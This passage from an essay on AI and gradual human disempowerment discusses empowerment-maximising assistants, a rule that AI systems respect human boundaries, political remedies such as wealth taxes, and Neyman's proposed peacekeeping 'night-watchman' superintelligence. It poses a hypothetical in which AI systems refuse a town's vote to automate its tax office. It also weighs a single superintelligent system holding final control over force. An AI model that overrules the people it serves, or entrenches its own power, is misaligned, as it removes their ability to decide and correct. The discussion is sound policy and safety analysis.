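The problem gets harder when a second person is involved. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's "empowerment", or influence on what happens next. In the latest version of the experiments, these assistants disempowered a bystander in 27% to 56% of the generated worlds, compared with 49% to 96% for assistants that guessed the user's goal. In one world, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user didn't need to go there. It disempowered the bystander by leaving her alone, which a rule to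 respect boundaries allows.

Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested these in 106 layouts where the one-sided assistant had weakened the bystander. The bystander had more empowerment than with the one-sided assistant in 52% of the layouts, and there was no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved fewer of her goals. These results don't count against Heitzig and Potham's formula, which includes everyone from the start. They do suggest that a company selling fair assistants would give each customer a slightly worse product, and that a rival could offer the one-sided kind.

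Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure of human power as a limit instead of a goal, so that an AI system could pursue other aims as long as human power never fell below its starting level. This comes closest to a rule that forbids disempowerment and permits other change. They warn that the limit may be impossible to satisfy. If people's power will fall whatever the system does, for instance because a rival is about to automate the town, every action, including doing nothing, breaks the rule.

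### Leaving the rest to politics

Perhaps boundary respect needs no repair and could serve as a minimum that every AI system has to meet, while people decide everything beyond it through politics. Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries isn't sufficient for safety, so on this view the rule can still be a good one even though the comfortable town shows its limits.

There is a good argument for keeping the minimum standard low. Suppose the residents vote to automate their tax office, and every AI system refuses because the change would reduce measured human power. The systems would be overruling the residents in order to protect the residents' control. People disagree about how much to automate, how to share the proceeds and which ways of life to preserve. They can repeal a bad law at the next election, but it may be much harder to change a rule that developers have trained into every AI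 system in the world.

Laws can also deal with totals, which a rule for a single AI system handles badly. A legislature can limit how much of an industry AI-run firms may own, require every company to have human owners, put part of the shares in a public fund, or tax the firms. If people and AI-run firms held equal wealth, and people's wealth grew by 3% a year and the firms' by 10%, an annual tax of 3.5% on the firms' wealth would keep the two equal, provided that people received and saved the money.

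The floor would protect some of the politics that this plan relies on. AI systems that respected boundaries on the legal reading wouldn't break into voting machines or beat up protesters. But gradual disempowerment can erode politics without any violation, so this plan works only if people pass the necessary laws while governments still depend on the public. The floor provides no way to tell when that time is running out.

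Countries would also have to resist economic and military pressure from each other.

### Whether enforced peace would help

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) proposes a way to remove the military part of that pressure. The leading powers would jointly build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than people, and its main job would be to keep the peace. Neyman assumes that researchers have already learned to make such systems trustworthy. The name comes from Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

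Neyman's night watchman works mainly between states and leaves ordinary murders to national police forces, whereas Dalrymple's looks after each citizen. Neyman's would stop invasions and large bioterrorist attacks, if necessary by destroying weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent other AI systems from becoming powerful enough to defeat it.

Some of the watchman's duties go beyond peacekeeping. Neyman wants it to block premature claims to outer space. He imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its claims in Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy, and argues that nobody today should feel bound by it, because the signatories couldn't speak for later generations and didn't know what they were giving away. The same reasoning applies to people who sign away control of an economy before they understand how AI will change it. But Neyman applies the argument to space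 and to permanent dictatorships enforced by AI, and doesn't propose that the watchman undo ordinary sales and contracts.

A commenter on the proposal lists gradual disempowerment among the catastrophes that could still happen under the watchman. The commenter adds that enforced peace might make this problem easier to solve, because states would feel less pressure to compete economically.

That is plausible, but it depends on why states compete. Suppose automating its administration is worth 3 points to a country, 2 because it would otherwise be weaker in a war and 1 because it saves money. Without the watchman, the country automates unless it values the control it would lose at more than 3 points. With the watchman, the military benefit disappears, so the country automates unless it values that control at more than 1 point. Enforced peace would therefore change the decision of countries that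 value the control at between 1 and 3 points. It would not stop companies from replacing their staff to undercut each other, because they don't do so out of fear of invasion.

Peace could also make agreements harder to enforce. Another commenter points out that war is the last resort in today's negotiations, so if the watchman forbids it, much depends on what replaces it. If everyone just keeps what they own when negotiations fail, a country whose AI-run firms are buying up the world's resources has no reason to bargain, and its neighbours can only offer or withhold trade.

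The watchman might also have trouble protecting culture. The commenter who raised gradual disempowerment worries that one country could use a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture through propaganda. The watchman could try to stop this, but it would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, which is the problem Critch left open.

The sharpest criticism in the discussion is that the plan is itself a form of mass disempowerment, because people would give a single machine the final say over force and hope that it used that power sparingly. Neyman anticipates this objection. He says that the watchman's role is narrow and that there should be a procedure for changing its duties or retiring it. But he thinks this should require a consensus of the world's major powers, so any one of them could keep the arrangement in place against everyone else's wishes.
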